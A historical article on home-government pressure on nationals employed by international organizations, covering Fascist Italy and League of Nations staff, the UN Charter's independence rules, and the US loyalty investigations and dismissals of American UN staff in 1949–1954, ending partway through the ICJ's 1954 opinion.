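# Home-government pressure on nationals employed by international organizations

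## The rule that international staff answer to no government, 1919–1946

An international civil servant, or official, works for an international organization such as the United Nations and answers only to it. New officials sign a promise to take no instructions from any government. But they keep their citizenship, and their home government keeps its ordinary powers over them. It can prosecute them, refuse them a passport, offer them a post or take one away. The problem dates from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, which built a permanent international staff in Geneva after the First World War. Since then, Fascist Italy, the Soviet Union, the United States and China have used some of these powers on their own nationals.

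Giuseppe Rocca, an Italian who compiled the League of Nations' *Monthly Bulletin of Statistics*, had a 21-year League contract but was also on leave from a ministry in Rome. Tollardo (2014), in *Italy and the League of Nations*, reconstructed his case from Italian, French and League archives. In September 1926 Rocca visited Francesco Nitti, a former Italian prime minister living in exile in France. Bernardo Attolico, the most senior Italian on the League's staff, heard of the visit, accused Rocca of political misbehaviour and ordered him to Rome to explain himself. Attolico was the Under Secretary-General in charge of the League's internal administration, so the order came from within the League. But it had nothing to do with the League's work, and Rocca could not obey it without accepting his government's control over his politics, which League staff were not free to do.

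Rocca refused to go. By his own account, Attolico then threatened him, his colleagues and his family. On 15 March 1927 Corrado Gini, who led Mussolini's new statistical institute, put a letter of resignation in front of Rocca, and he signed it. He later said that he had not read it and had signed to make the pressure stop. His passport was due to expire on 18 June. At the start of that month he took a week's leave and sailed from Cherbourg for North America. The League ended his contract on 8 June, before his explanation arrived, and in July it refused to reopen the matter. Rocca then appealed to the League's Administrative Tribunal, a new internal court for disputes between staff and management, but it could not take up the case because its powers covered only decisions made from 1 January 1928.

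The evidence for the threats comes largely from Rocca's letters, and he wrote the main one to get his job back. But Giuseppe Righetti, another Italian on the staff, told Mussolini's private office in February 1927 that he had spoken to Rocca repeatedly and laid out the consequences of further resistance. French diplomats in Geneva also named Righetti as a key figure in the threats. Sir Eric Drummond, the League's Secretary-General, knew of Rocca's trouble by 23 February and told his deputy to keep it confidential, since "the slightest publicity might do incalculable harm". It is less clear how far Rome directed the campaign. Rocca thought Attolico and Gini were acting out of zeal, without orders from above.

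A home government can press an official in five main ways:

- Criminal law: it can make it an offence to take or keep an international post without its consent, or prosecute the official for something else.
- Control of appointment and return: it can block a candidate, call an employee home, or refuse to have one back in the national service.
- Money: it can tax an official's salary, top it up, or hold out a pension or a future job.
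- Passports and travel: it can let a passport lapse, or keep an official who comes home on leave from going abroad again.
- Threats to family: it can reach relatives who live at home, whatever the official's own legal protection.

### From national secretaries to an international staff

The League's founders did not set out to create a staff that answered to no government. The Covenant, the League's founding treaty, provided for a Secretary-General and "such secretaries and staff as may be required", but it had no rule on whom the staff should obey. In his Oxford lecture *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, Hammarskjöld (1961), the UN's second Secretary-General, described an early plan under which staff would have answered to their own governments. Sir Maurice Hankey, a British official to whom the Allies had offered the top post, proposed nine national secretaries, each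 with a staff of compatriots. They would have taken turns as secretary to the League's Council, its executive body.

Hankey was following precedent. The prewar international bureaux had relied on secondment, in which a government lends its own employee to an organization for a fixed term, with a right or a duty to return. *Staff of the United Nations Secretariat* (1976), a law-journal article, quotes a later UN tribunal judgment that identified three parties to a secondment, the releasing employer, the receiving organization and the employee. The releasing employer matters most to the employee in the long run, because it decides what he or she comes back to. A career appointment, by contrast, has no end date and does not depend on a government's support.

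Drummond, who became the first Secretary-General, wanted a single staff that would work for the League alone. Arthur Balfour, the British member of the Council, wrote the classic statement of this idea in a report that the Universal Rights Group's *The independence of the international civil service* dates to May 1920. Once appointed, Balfour wrote, members of the Secretariat are "no longer the servants of the country of which they are citizens" and for the time being serve only the League. He added that no nation or group of nations should have a monopoly on the posts. Staff regulations later required officials to act with only the League's interests in view and barred them from seeking or receiving instructions from any government.

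A commission of experts under the French politician Georges Noblemaire considered the practical side of international staffing in 1921. It is best known for the Noblemaire principle, that an international organization should match the pay of the best-paid national civil service, then the British. The aim was to recruit good people of every nationality. The principle also matters for independence, because officials who can live on their international salary need less extra money from home.

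Drummond took his model from Whitehall, where permanent officials traditionally carry out decisions and take no side in politics. Hammarskjöld thought the League's system depended on such officials, who could be neutral because a higher political body made the political choices. The top of the Secretariat never fitted the model well. *The German Attempt to Reform the League* (Lee, 1977) describes a structure of Secretary-General, deputy and Under Secretaries-General that gave every great power a place in the management. Germany received its own allotment of posts when it joined in 1926. Italy also had a place in this structure, so the Italian government had a man in the Secretariat's management whose position owed a good deal to his nationality.

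### Italian and German pressure on League staff

Some Italian officials took their government's side without being pressed. On 11 June 1926 anti-Fascists met in the Plainpalais district of Geneva to mark the murder of Giacomo Matteotti, a socialist deputy killed by a Fascist squad two years before. Local Fascists, including five senior Italian League officials, came to disrupt the meeting. A brawl broke out in a hall of about 600 people, and someone fired a gun. Tollardo notes that three of the five officials were still employed by the Italian state. One of the three, an army captain working on disarmament, told the League's inquiry that international solidarity did not require anyone to give up the idea of the nation. The inquiry found that the officials had been seriously imprudent and had broken staff rules. Drummond told them that their conduct had been imprudent and that he trusted they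 would be careful in future. He went no further, although the Swiss government, as host state (the state where the organization has its seat), was complaining that people with immunity had joined in a riot.

A year later Italy put its claim over such people into law. While the bill was pending, The Spectator (1927) reported that no Italian could work for the League without the government's consent, which the government could withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The magazine remarked that this would make every Italian "an Italian agent first and an employee of the League second". Under the law of 16 June 1927, an Italian who took or kept an international post against the government's wishes faced a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of citizenship. Drummond had protested in March, when he heard of the draft. Giacomo Paulucci di Calboli, who was succeeding Attolico in Geneva,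 replied that the law was only meant to stop Italians abroad from forgetting their duties to their country.

Paulucci came to Geneva from Mussolini's private office, and five years later he reported his results to Mussolini. By his count, 6 of the 24 Italians on the League's staff belonged to the Fascist Party in 1927, and 20 of 43 did in 1932. Among the higher officials, the number rose from 5 of 10 to 11 of 13. Much of the increase came from Paulucci filling posts with party members, but he also persuaded some existing staff to join.

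These numbers should be read with caution, because Paulucci was advertising his own success and party membership was a poor measure of obedience. Giuseppe Bruccoleri, of the League's information section, still had no party card in 1932. Yet he had written to Paulucci in 1926 that he had passed confidential information to Rome during the Corfu crisis of 1923, when Italy occupied the Greek island, and that he could provide such services because his colleagues thought him neutral. Paulucci likewise kept another official, Marcello Roddolo, out of the party for a time because it was convenient to have someone reliable in Geneva without a Fascist label. Pietro Stoppani, a liberal who rose to be a director, never joined and got by through technical work and good personal relations with Paulucci, though an outsider could hardly have distinguished his case from Bruccoleri's.

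Tollardo argues that Drummond put up with this because he had neither the legal power nor the political support to do otherwise. Italy was the third most powerful member of the League, and no member state wanted the Secretariat to judge the careers of its nationals. This explanation seems right about the law in 1927, but it is less convincing as an excuse in the case of Rocca, whose contract the League itself could keep or end.

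Italy also attacked the principle openly. *League of Nations*, a newspaper item of August 1930, summarized an Italian report against the "British conception" of an international civil service independent of governments. The Italian argument was partly about the quality of staff. It held that good officials do not fear for the renewal of their contracts, that permanent posts protect mediocre ones, and that the specialists the League needed would not want to spend their lives in an international bureaucracy. The argument has some merit, and later reformers with no Fascist sympathies have said much the same about tenure. But fixed contracts also make it easier for a home government to have an independent official removed, and Italy by then had a law for that purpose.

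The League formally responded in 1932 by introducing a declaration of loyalty for its staff. The Universal Rights Group credits Drummond with the wording, which in substance repeated the staff regulations. Officials undertook to serve only the League's interests and to take no instructions from outside. The response was weak because it placed the duty on the officials, who were the ones under pressure, and none on Italy. Officials who were already party members when they came to Geneva could also sign it as easily as anyone else. Paulucci sent Mussolini his membership figures in October of the same year.

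Mussolini took Italy out of the League in December 1937. Within days the consulate in Geneva called in the remaining Italian officials and asked them to resign. According to *Italians at Geneva* (1937), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the *Dominion*, the consulate assured them that there would be no pressure but hinted that those who stayed "would have to take the consequences". Six weeks later Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that the League had employed 31 Italian officials in October 1937. Five had since resigned and left, and five more resignations would take effect in six months (Hansard, 1938). As far as Eden knew, about two thirds had not resigned, despite the consulate's request.

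Eden's list also included eleven Germans, four years after Hitler announced that Germany was leaving the League. Hammarskjöld wrote that the behaviour of German and Italian Fascists had revealed the danger of national pressure "corroding the concept of international loyalty". A staff list cannot show where the loyalties of the eleven Germans or of Bruccoleri lay, so the fact that the Germans stayed does not refute Hammarskjöld.

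### The Charter rules of 1945

Former League officials began to draw lessons before the war was over. *Digesting the League of Nations* (Auberer 2016) describes a group of them at Chatham House, the London institute of international affairs, who published an assessment of the Secretariat to help whatever organization came next. The states that wrote the UN Charter at San Francisco in 1945 kept the League's principle and moved it from the staff rules into the treaty.

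Under the first paragraph of Article 100, the Secretary-General and the staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and they must avoid any action that might reflect on their position as international officials. This repeats the League regulation almost word for word. In the second paragraph, each member state undertakes to respect the "exclusively international character" of the staff's responsibilities and "not to seek to influence them in the discharge of their responsibilities". The United Nations, in its running commentary on the Charter, treats the governments' duty as the corollary of the staff's. China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed the article jointly, and the conference accepted it unanimously.

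The second paragraph of Article 100 matters most for the history that follows, because a UN member that repeated Italy's conduct of the 1920s would breach it. Its reach is uncertain in some cases. A government that tells an official how to draft a report is plainly seeking to influence the discharge of the official's responsibilities. But a government that investigates the same official's private politics, or declines to renew a passport, can say that it is applying its ordinary law to a citizen and has no interest in the report. Article 100 provides no test for whether that explanation is a pretext, and it sets no penalty.

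Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff according to regulations set by the General Assembly. The "paramount consideration" is to secure the highest standards of efficiency, competence and integrity, and the Secretary-General must also pay "due regard" to recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible. Merit comes first, but the geographical provision gives every government a reason to count its nationals. At San Francisco, the Soviet, Ukrainian and Belgian delegates already took "geographical basis" to mean the nationality of individual states, while the Greek comments suggested it meant regions. In 1976, *Staff of the United Nations Secretariat* complained that some states had successfully claimed certain posts as their permanent "preserves".

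At the Preparatory Commission, which met in London to set up the United Nations, one delegation proposed that every appointment require the consent of the candidate's own government. It argued that the Secretariat could do little without the confidence of governments, that prior approval would secure that confidence, and that officials, once appointed, would be as independent as anyone else. A large majority rejected the proposal. According to Hammarskjöld, they feared that giving governments particular rights over appointments would let them put indirect political pressure on the Secretary-General. The Commission thus refused to grant UN members part of the power that Italy had given itself by law in 1927. But it could not stop a state from passing such a law at home, or from supplying all its candidates through official channels, as the Soviet Union later did through its system of secondment.

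The third support for the rule is Article 105, which entitles UN officials to the privileges and immunities "necessary for the independent exercise of their functions". According to Hammarskjöld, the delegates at San Francisco foresaw that an official's independence might conflict with his own country's position, and intended immunity to protect him if it did.

### Functional immunity and waiver

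The General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations on 13 February 1946 and offered it to each member state for accession (United Nations, 1946). The Convention gives the Secretary-General and the Assistant Secretaries-General the full immunities of diplomats. Other officials receive functional immunity under Section 18, which protects them from legal process for "words spoken or written and all acts performed by them in their official capacity". A statistician who publishes a figure that embarrasses a government is therefore immune from legal process over the figure, but not over a traffic accident on the way home. This rule would have given Rocca little protection, because his accusers objected to a visit he made to Nitti in his own time, as an acquaintance.

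Waiver is the decision to lift that immunity in a particular case. Under Section 20, immunity exists in the interests of the UN, not for the official's personal benefit. The Secretary-General has "the right and the duty to waive the immunity of any ..." when, in his opinion, it would impede the course of justice and lifting it would not harm the interests of the UN. Neither the official nor the home government has a say in the decision. Section 21 favours cooperation, since it requires the UN to help national authorities with the proper administration of justice and to prevent abuse of immunities. A government that wants to question or try an official therefore has to persuade or pressure one person, the executive head (the chief officer of the organization), and the official's safety comes to depend on how that person responds. Drummond's handling of Rocca is not an encouraging precedent.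 The Security Council holds the power to waive the Secretary-General's own immunity.

The Convention's wording suggests that officials may claim functional immunity against their own state as well as abroad. Section 15 prevents national delegates to the UN from relying on their main immunities against the authorities of their own country, but the article on officials contains no such exception. In practice, states have not always accepted that officials have this immunity at home.

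### The present oath and standards of conduct

The promise that UN staff sign today derives directly from Drummond's. Under Staff Regulation 1.1(b), new staff declare that they will exercise their functions "in all loyalty, discretion and conscience" and regulate their conduct "with the interests of the United Nations only in view". They also promise "not to seek or accept instructions" about their duties from any government or other outside source, and to respect the staff regulations and rules. *Guidance on Political Activities*, a paper from FICSA, the federation of international staff associations, includes this regulation in its list for members unsure how far they may go in politics. "Accept" is a small improvement on "receive", the word used in Article 100, because officials cannot prevent an instruction from arriving but can decline to act on it.

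A longer code fills in the detail. The International Civil Service Commission, which regulates conditions of service across the UN system, gives the current version the date 2026 in the ICSC's *Standards of conduct* (2026). It takes the place of the 2013 text, after a review that began in 2022, according to the UN Digital Library's *Standards of Conduct for the International Civil Service*. The code itself, the United Nations' *Standards of conduct for the international civil service*, runs to 65 paragraphs, and several of them bear on home governments:

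- International civil servants are not representatives of governments "in any sense". This applies equally to those on secondment (paragraph 8).
- Governments and organizations should not put officials in a position where their international and national loyalties may conflict (paragraph 42).
- Officials should not take extra pay from a government before, during or after an assignment if the payment relates to it, and governments should not offer it (paragraph 62).
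- Officials may belong to a political party if its prevailing views and the obligations of membership are consistent with their oath (paragraph 60).
- Only the executive head can waive an official's immunity or determine its scope (paragraph 54).

The code's wording is stricter for officials than for governments. Officials "shall neither seek nor receive" instructions, while "it is understood" that governments will refrain from undue influence, including when an official is looking for a job with them, and will not intervene in appointments and promotions. A code of staff conduct can go little further, because each organization puts it into effect through its own staff regulations and rules, which do not bind states.

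### What the oath cannot do

An official may keep the oath fully and still be in Rocca's position. The oath gives the home government no new reason to hold back and the official no new defence. Any protection has to come from the Charter, the Convention or the executive head's conduct, and it varies a good deal with the kind of pressure.

International officials are best protected against criminal prosecution, because Section 18 covers their official acts. A determined government can still easily get round this protection by charging an official over a private matter or something that happened before the appointment. A government's control over a seconded official's return to national service is harder to limit. Article 100 forbids it to use the official's future career to apply pressure, but nobody can make a ministry promote someone it has decided to pass over.

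Some governments kept their hold over their nationals' taxes and national service from the start. The Convention exempts officials from tax on their UN salaries and from national service. The committee that prepared it reported to the General Assembly that the United States had entered reservations on both points for its own citizens, on the ground that only Congress could exempt them (United Nations, 1946). The Soviet, Ukrainian and Byelorussian delegations had reserved their position on national service. The objectors thus included the two most powerful members of the new organization.

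The Convention's limits are clearest in its treatment of passports and family. Section 18 exempts officials and their dependants from immigration restrictions, which helps in the country where they work, and the UN can issue its officials a travel document, the laissez-passer. If an official's government has cut them off, neither provides a nationality or a country to live in after the job ends. Parents, brothers and sisters at home have no status under the Convention unless they depend on the official for support.

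The current standards bar staff from criticizing or trying to discredit a government and from airing personal grievances in public. Both rules are reasonable, but together they mean that an official under threat from the home government has to rely on the organization to speak out. Under the standards, staff should consult their supervisors if instructions from a host country endanger their independence, but there is no matching procedure for threats from the home government.

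In 1986, when arrests of UN staff were rising, Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar told a committee of the General Assembly that the independence of officials did not necessarily depend on permanent appointments. According to the United Nations' summary of his remarks, staff would stay independent as long as they knew that in doing their work they would be safe from interference, prosecution, loss of freedom or death.

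## The investigation and dismissal of American UN staff, 1949–1954

The United States was one of the four powers that proposed Article 100, and in the UN's first years it stayed out of recruitment. Trygve Lie of Norway, who became the first Secretary-General in 1946, had to hire a large staff quickly and asked Washington to help him find well-qualified Americans. The US government declined because it did not want to appear to influence his choices. Lie told the General Assembly this in March 1953, and the Liberian delegate quoted his speech at length three weeks later, at the UN General Assembly's *421st Plenary Meeting* (1953). By then American investigators were pursuing some of the people Lie had hired without that help. According to an annex to Lie's report on personnel, many of them had joined in the early rush, most had come from US government service, and nobody had reported anything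 against them.

### The secret arrangement of 1949

In the autumn of 1949 the State Department began to worry that American Communists were getting into the Secretariat. Under a secret arrangement with Lie, it sent him adverse comments on some of his American employees and on a number of applicants. Matthews (1953) described the arrangement in a secret circular to 62 American posts abroad, *The Acting Secretary of State (Matthews) to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*. Because of the rules on classified information, the Department could comment only "in the most summary terms", so Lie learned little about why it objected to a person.

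Lie believed at the time that he had no authority to dismiss anyone for being a Communist, so when he ended a Communist's employment, he had to use some other power in the staff regulations. The official could dispute the stated ground but had no way to answer the comment that had prompted the decision.

The exact terms of the arrangement are unknown. The State Department's historians found no record of it in the files for 1949 or later, and in 1953 Department officials were trying to work out how it had begun. But there is little doubt that it existed. At a 1963 hearing, included in the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *State Department Security* (1966), the subcommittee's chief counsel recalled earlier testimony about an unofficial "working agreement" of this kind.

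Secretary of State Dean Acheson defended the policy in a letter he handed to a senator in October 1952, *The Secretary of State to Senator Alexander Wiley* (1952). He wrote that the United States could not seek to instruct the Secretary-General or his staff. But it did tell the UN what it knew about American Communists whom the UN employed or was considering hiring, and what Lie did with the information was "a matter for him to decide". Acheson also played down the security risk, saying that fewer than 100 nationals of Iron Curtain countries worked in the New York Secretariat, less than 4 per cent of the staff, and that the United States sent the UN no classified information.

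Acheson's argument about Article 100 had some merit, since the article does not forbid a government to give the Secretary-General information. If the State Department had evidence that an official was a spy, Lie needed to know. But in 1945 the Preparatory Commission had refused to give governments a say in the appointment of their nationals, and the arrangement gave the United States some of that say. Because it was secret, neither the other member states nor the officials concerned could object.

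### The grand jury and the Senate hearings

In the summer of 1952, a federal grand jury in New York began to investigate American Communists at the UN. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that hears evidence in secret and decides whether to bring charges. Two congressional subcommittees, including the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee, ran their own inquiries. About 2,000 Americans then worked for the UN, according to Time. The United States was fighting Chinese and North Korean forces in Korea, and Lie later reminded the Assembly that the war had caused over 130,000 American casualties and added to the fear of Communists at home.

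The Senate subcommittee at first promised to stay out of the UN's own affairs, but the Harvard Crimson article *Plate Glass and Politics* reported that the promise did not last. When Lie ordered his staff to stay silent about official UN business, Senator Herbert O'Conor complained that the order obstructed the inquiry, and he threatened to have any witness who obeyed it punished for contempt.

Several witnesses, some of them UN employees, invoked the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, under which nobody can be forced to testify against themselves in a criminal case. They refused to answer questions about espionage, subversion, and past or present membership of the Communist Party. Lie suspended some of the UN employees or put them on leave, and then dismissed them.

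The grand jury indicted nobody, but it issued a presentment, a written statement of its findings, that criticized both the UN and the State Department. Several witnesses had refused to answer the most important questions, so the lack of indictments does not prove that every witness was innocent. However, the US government had subpoenas and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) at its disposal, and the inquiry gave Lie no criminal charge to act on, only the witnesses' refusals to answer.

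Abraham Feller, an American who was the UN's General Counsel, advised Lie throughout this period. He killed himself in New York on 13 November 1952, and Lie blamed the strain of the investigations. Lie had announced his own resignation three days earlier. Urquhart wrote in *Character Sketches* that Lie was under attack from the Soviet Union on the left and from Senator Joseph McCarthy and others on the right. The five members of the communist bloc had refused since 1950 to recognize him as Secretary-General because he had supported the UN's action in Korea. Their refusal made it harder for him to quarrel with the United States as well.

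### The Commission of Jurists

Lie had appointed a Commission of Jurists on 20 October 1952 to give him outside legal advice. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1952) lists its three members. William D. Mitchell had been US Attorney General under President Hoover, Sir Edwin Herbert had directed British censorship during the war, and P. Veldekens was a Belgian professor of law. On 29 November they advised unanimously that Lie could and should dismiss active members of the US Communist Party.

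In *U.N. Judgment Day*, a hostile American pamphlet of 1953, Widener accused Lie of betraying the jurists' opinion after accepting it. Her conclusions are partisan, but her quotations from the opinion, UN documents and the press are useful. The jurists began by claiming that all Lie's questions arose from a special relationship between the UN and its host country. Other member states could control their nationals' travel to New York by issuing or refusing passports, but the United States could not, because Americans needed no passport to get there. The jurists thought a host state in this position deserved special consideration. As The New York Times summarized their view, the United States could insist that the UN keep nobody on its staff there whom the American government considered disloyal or subversive. This applied to foreigners as well as Americans, but not to nationals of the Soviet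 bloc.

The jurists reasoned that a person may invoke the Fifth Amendment only if he believes, or his lawyer tells him, that his answer would be evidence of a crime. They therefore held that an official who invoked it had either admitted to a fear of prosecution or misused the privilege, and concluded that Lie should dismiss such officials. They added that he need not pay termination indemnities, the usual compensation for losing a post, to anyone he dismissed for a breach of duty to the UN or for serious misconduct.

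The jurists also advised Lie to dismiss or refuse to employ any American he had reasonable grounds to believe had engaged, was engaging, or was likely to engage in espionage or subversion against the United States. They said the United States should give him the information he needed to decide.

Part of this is compatible with Article 100, since an official who works to overthrow the government of a member state plainly breaches its first paragraph. The jurists also left the final decision to the Secretary-General. If Lie had received detailed evidence and judged it himself, he would have been taking advice rather than instructions.

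The test, however, also covered people who were merely "likely" to engage in subversion. Nobody can check such a prediction against the official's conduct, and Lie would have had to make it from summaries written by the official's own government. In practice the government would often have made the decision, which comes close to the prior consent that the Preparatory Commission had rejected.

The argument from the host country is the weakest part of the opinion. The Charter has one rule for all member states and does not give the host more influence. The point about passports counts against the jurists, since it shows only that the United States lacked one of the means other governments used to control their nationals. Under the exception for the Soviet bloc, a Polish Communist could keep his post while an American Communist lost hers. The exception was realistic, because communist states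 were entitled to have nationals on the staff, but it made an official's political rights depend on nationality.

The opinion addressed a real security problem, since a spy on the UN staff in New York could do harm whatever documents the UN held. But functional immunity does not cover espionage, so the United States could have prosecuted a spy without Lie's help. The jurists' inference from a refusal to answer under the Fifth Amendment did not supply the missing evidence of espionage, because a truthful answer about party membership could be dangerous even to someone who had never spied. American courts had already convicted leaders of the Communist Party under the Smith Act, a 1940 law against advocating the violent overthrow of the government.

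### Lie's dismissals

On 5 December 1952 Lie told his staff that he would base his personnel policy on the jurists' conclusions. Six days later, Acheson (1952) recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* that President Truman wanted to do his best to meet the jurists' proposal. On 9 January 1953 Truman signed Executive Order 10422, which set up loyalty investigations of Americans at the UN.

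Lie then began to qualify his support for the opinion. On 16 December Carlos Romulo of the Philippines, who chaired the Assembly's administrative and budgetary committee (the Fifth Committee), said that Lie had not bound himself to "every argument or every single word" of it. On 1 April 1953 Lie told the Assembly that he had never accepted the recommendation to give special consideration to the host country. By then he had already dismissed people based on the opinion.

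Twenty-one of the dismissed Americans appealed to the UN Administrative Tribunal, which the General Assembly had created in 1949. Widener counts ten who had held temporary or "temporary-indefinite" contracts. The staff regulations allowed the Secretary-General to end such a contract if he thought this was in the interest of the United Nations. The other eleven had permanent contracts, which he could not end so freely. They were dismissed for invoking the Fifth Amendment, which the jurists considered a breach of duty amounting to serious misconduct.

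Lie paid the eleven their termination indemnities, although the staff regulations forbade such payments in cases of serious misconduct. The UN's lawyers later called the payment "an act of grace". Widener was outraged, but she also saw the legal difficulty it created: "If these people were guilty, then why pay them indemnities?" Lie may simply have wanted to make the dismissals less harsh, but the payment made it hard for him to argue in court that he had dismissed them for serious misconduct.

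### The General Assembly debate of 1953

Lie put his case to the Assembly on 10 March 1953 and asked the delegates to decide whether he had been right. He argued that he had always held all staff to the same rule, which barred subversion against any member state's government. He aimed to give host countries and other members reasonable assurance about their security while keeping the Secretariat independent. He also complained that the Soviet Union had never let him choose freely among its nationals, which he called a violation of the Charter.

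His officials had also argued to the State Department in December that the UN commonly asked national authorities about local staff, and had done so for all of the several hundred French nationals it hired for the Assembly's sessions in Paris in 1948 and 1951. The comparison has some force, because it shows that inquiries to home governments were not unusual. But those jobs were temporary, and a check before a short appointment is much less threatening than the dismissal of a permanent official after years of service.

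Lie's strongest argument was practical, and the State Department made it more frankly than he could. Matthews's circular warned that if the Assembly stood in the way, Congress would probably withhold money from the UN or make it a crime for Americans to work there without clearance. The Senate did pass a bill that provided for up to five years in prison and a fine of $10,000 for any American who took a UN post without security clearance from the Attorney General. The longest prison term under the Italian law of 1927 was one year. The State Department never supported the American bill, and it did not become law, but in early 1953 nobody could be sure it would fail.

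Matthews expected most governments to accept the jurists' recommendations only if convinced that this was the sole way to keep American support for the UN. When the Assembly put off the debate in December, India, Canada, the Netherlands, Egypt, Belgium, Sweden, Mexico and France, several of them close American allies, had already shown considerable reservations about the jurists' opinion. Members of several delegations had told the Americans privately that the opinion would leave staff "so subject to the dictates of their own Governments" that an independent Secretariat would become impossible.

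In the debate, India observed that many other countries hosted UN bodies and might one day be in the same position. Liberia's delegate, Mr. Cooper, followed this up. He sympathized with Washington and thought that each state must be the sole judge of its own security and its citizens' loyalty, but he also insisted that the Secretary-General could not have a separate personnel policy for each nationality. These positions are hard to combine. If every state judges its own citizens' loyalty and the Secretary-General must act on those judgments, then all governments acquire the power that the United States was claiming.

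Britain was the most helpful to Lie. Its delegate accepted his report with one or two reservations, said that the Secretariat's independence had to be balanced against the security of member states, and warned the Assembly not to try to take over the Secretary-General's job. Poland was the most hostile. On 31 March its delegate accused Lie in the General Assembly of trying to break the Staff Association, and said that he had dismissed three members of its committee, including the chairman and the secretary, as early as the end of 1950. The delegate cited Tribunal rulings that several of the dismissals were illegal. Poland was poorly placed to defend independent officials, given how the Soviet bloc supplied its own staff, but the rulings showed that Lie had lost cases over his treatment of staff before the Americans appealed.

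The Assembly did not answer Lie's question. In its resolution of 1 April 1953, as summarized in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Fifth Committee*, it asked the Secretary-General for a progress report on personnel policy at the next session and for recommendations on any further action. Nine days later, Dag Hammarskjöld succeeded Lie as Secretary-General.

### Hammarskjöld and the FBI

Lie had let American investigators work inside UN headquarters, where FBI agents could question officials with the apparent consent of their employer. Laugier (1953), a former Assistant Secretary-General writing in the French newspaper *Combat*, criticized Lie for this and argued that he had used the jurists' opinion as a pretext for giving in to American requests. Hammarskjöld ended the practice and had the FBI leave the building.

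Keeping agents out of the building did not stop them from questioning staff elsewhere, and Hammarskjöld found this harder to deal with. United Nations correspondence from May 1953 includes his draft advice for officials whom the FBI approached on matters other than the loyalty investigations. He started from the principle that staff should cooperate with the law and answer proper questions, although they had no specific legal duty to reply to an agent. He then listed three subjects on which they should not answer:

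- unpublished official business that they knew about through their work;
- their own or a colleague's contacts with the authorities of their home country;
- their own or a colleague's political or religious views, unless the question concerned a possible crime under American law.

The second and third items went beyond the text of the staff regulations. Hammarskjöld based the second on the Charter's ethical standards, reasoning that an official should not give one government information about another. He based the third on the right of staff to keep their political and religious convictions. He also wanted the UN to seek a lasting solution as soon as possible, preferably a procedure like the one host countries use to question members of a diplomatic mission.

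Hammarskjöld's senior staff concluded that the letter was too risky to send. Constantin Stavropoulos, who ran the Legal Department, reported their objections to him on 22 May. They argued that if the letter became public, it would appear to obstruct criminal investigations and to have no basis in law. In an espionage case, for example, the FBI might have good reason to ask about an official's contacts with a foreign government. They preferred to rely on the existing rule about confidential official business, and proposed that Hammarskjöld either wait or send a shorter version. This was probably sound legal advice, but it left American officials to decide whether to discuss a colleague's politics with an agent of their own government.

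The dismissals continued after Lie left. The same letter mentions Eda Glaser, whose dismissal that month had made the front page of The New York Times. Stavropoulos was annoyed that the press had overlooked what he regarded as Hammarskjöld's new policy of due process. Glaser's lawyer had already told the Tribunal's secretary that she would appeal.

### The Tribunal's judgments of 1953

American officials did not expect much trouble from the Tribunal. Franklin's *Memorandum for the Files* (1953) records a meeting on 5 August at which George Ingram of the State Department briefed the new board that would review the loyalty of Americans at international organizations. Ingram told its members that, because of the jurists' report, the Secretary-General could now remove disloyal Americans without being bound by the Tribunal. He hoped the board's information would help in "getting rid of undesirable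 Americans".

Less than four weeks later, on 1 September 1953, the Tribunal ruled that eleven of the 21 dismissals were illegal. It ordered the UN to reinstate four people with full back pay. The other seven had asked for money instead of their jobs and received between $6,000 and $40,000 each. The highest award went to an anthropologist and specialist on Africa. Time reported that the Tribunal considered this field very narrow. Each of the eleven also received $300 for legal costs.

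According to Widener, the eleven applicants with permanent contracts won and all ten with temporary contracts lost. If so, the kind of contract mattered more than what an official had refused to tell the Senate. Secretary-General Lie could dismiss permanent staff only on a ground that the staff regulations recognized, and an opinion from three eminent lawyers was not such a ground. He needed no such ground to dismiss the temporary staff, although they had taken the same oath and faced the same questions.

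None of the eleven returned to work at the UN, though four wanted to. Under Article 9 of its Statute, the Tribunal could order the Secretary-General to cancel a dismissal. But if he considered this "impossible or inadvisable" in exceptional circumstances, the Tribunal had to award compensation instead. Hammarskjöld declined to take the four back. The awards to all eleven totaled $179,420.

In November Hammarskjöld proposed changes to the staff regulations on integrity, political activity and the termination of permanent appointments. On 9 December the Assembly also rewrote Article 9 of the Tribunal's statute. The Secretary-General no longer needed exceptional circumstances to pay compensation instead of reinstating an official. He only had to decide within thirty days that this was in the interest of the United Nations. Compensation could not normally exceed two years' net base salary, although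 the Tribunal could award more in exceptional cases if it gave reasons. An organization under pressure from a powerful member could now estimate the cost of dismissing an official illegally.

### The International Court's opinion of 1954

Hammarskjöld asked the Assembly for the $179,420, and its expert advisory committee on the budget agreed. Time's *Defeat for the U.S* recounts that the United States objected to paying and asked the Assembly to overrule the Tribunal. The objection carried weight because the United States contributed about 35 per cent of the regular budget. On the day it amended the Statute, the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on whether the Assembly had the right "on any grounds" to refuse to give effect to an award to an official whose contract the UN had ended without his or her consent.

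Only governments and international organizations could address the International Court of Justice, so in January 1954 the Court told a federation of international staff associations that it could not receive a statement from the federation. Stavropoulos appeared for the Secretary-General, who had lost to the eleven staff members before the Tribunal. *Dismissals by UN*, a contemporary newspaper report in the Papers Past archive, reports that France, Britain and the Netherlands argued that the Assembly had to respect the awards, while the United States and Greece argued that it did not.

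On 13 July 1954 the International Court of Justice decided by nine votes to three, in *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal*, that the Assembly had no such right. The Court first considered what kind of body the Assembly had created. The Statute called it a tribunal, gave it power to "pass judgment" and to settle disputes about its own competence, and made its judgments "final and without appeal". The Tribunal could also order the Secretary-General to reverse a decision, a power the Assembly would hardly have given an advisory committee. The Court concluded that the Tribunal was a genuine judicial body whose judgments bound the parties to a dispute.

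The next step was to identify the parties. When the Secretary-General signs an employment contract, he acts for the United Nations as a whole, so the official's case before the Tribunal is against the organization, not the Secretary-General personally. A judgment against the organization binds all its organs, including the Assembly. The Assembly could have provided for an appeal when it wrote the Statute but chose not to. In 1946 a Belgian delegate asked whether the Assembly could revise the Tribunal's decisions, and the committee's rapporteur answered that there could be no appeal, because further delay might harm staff morale.

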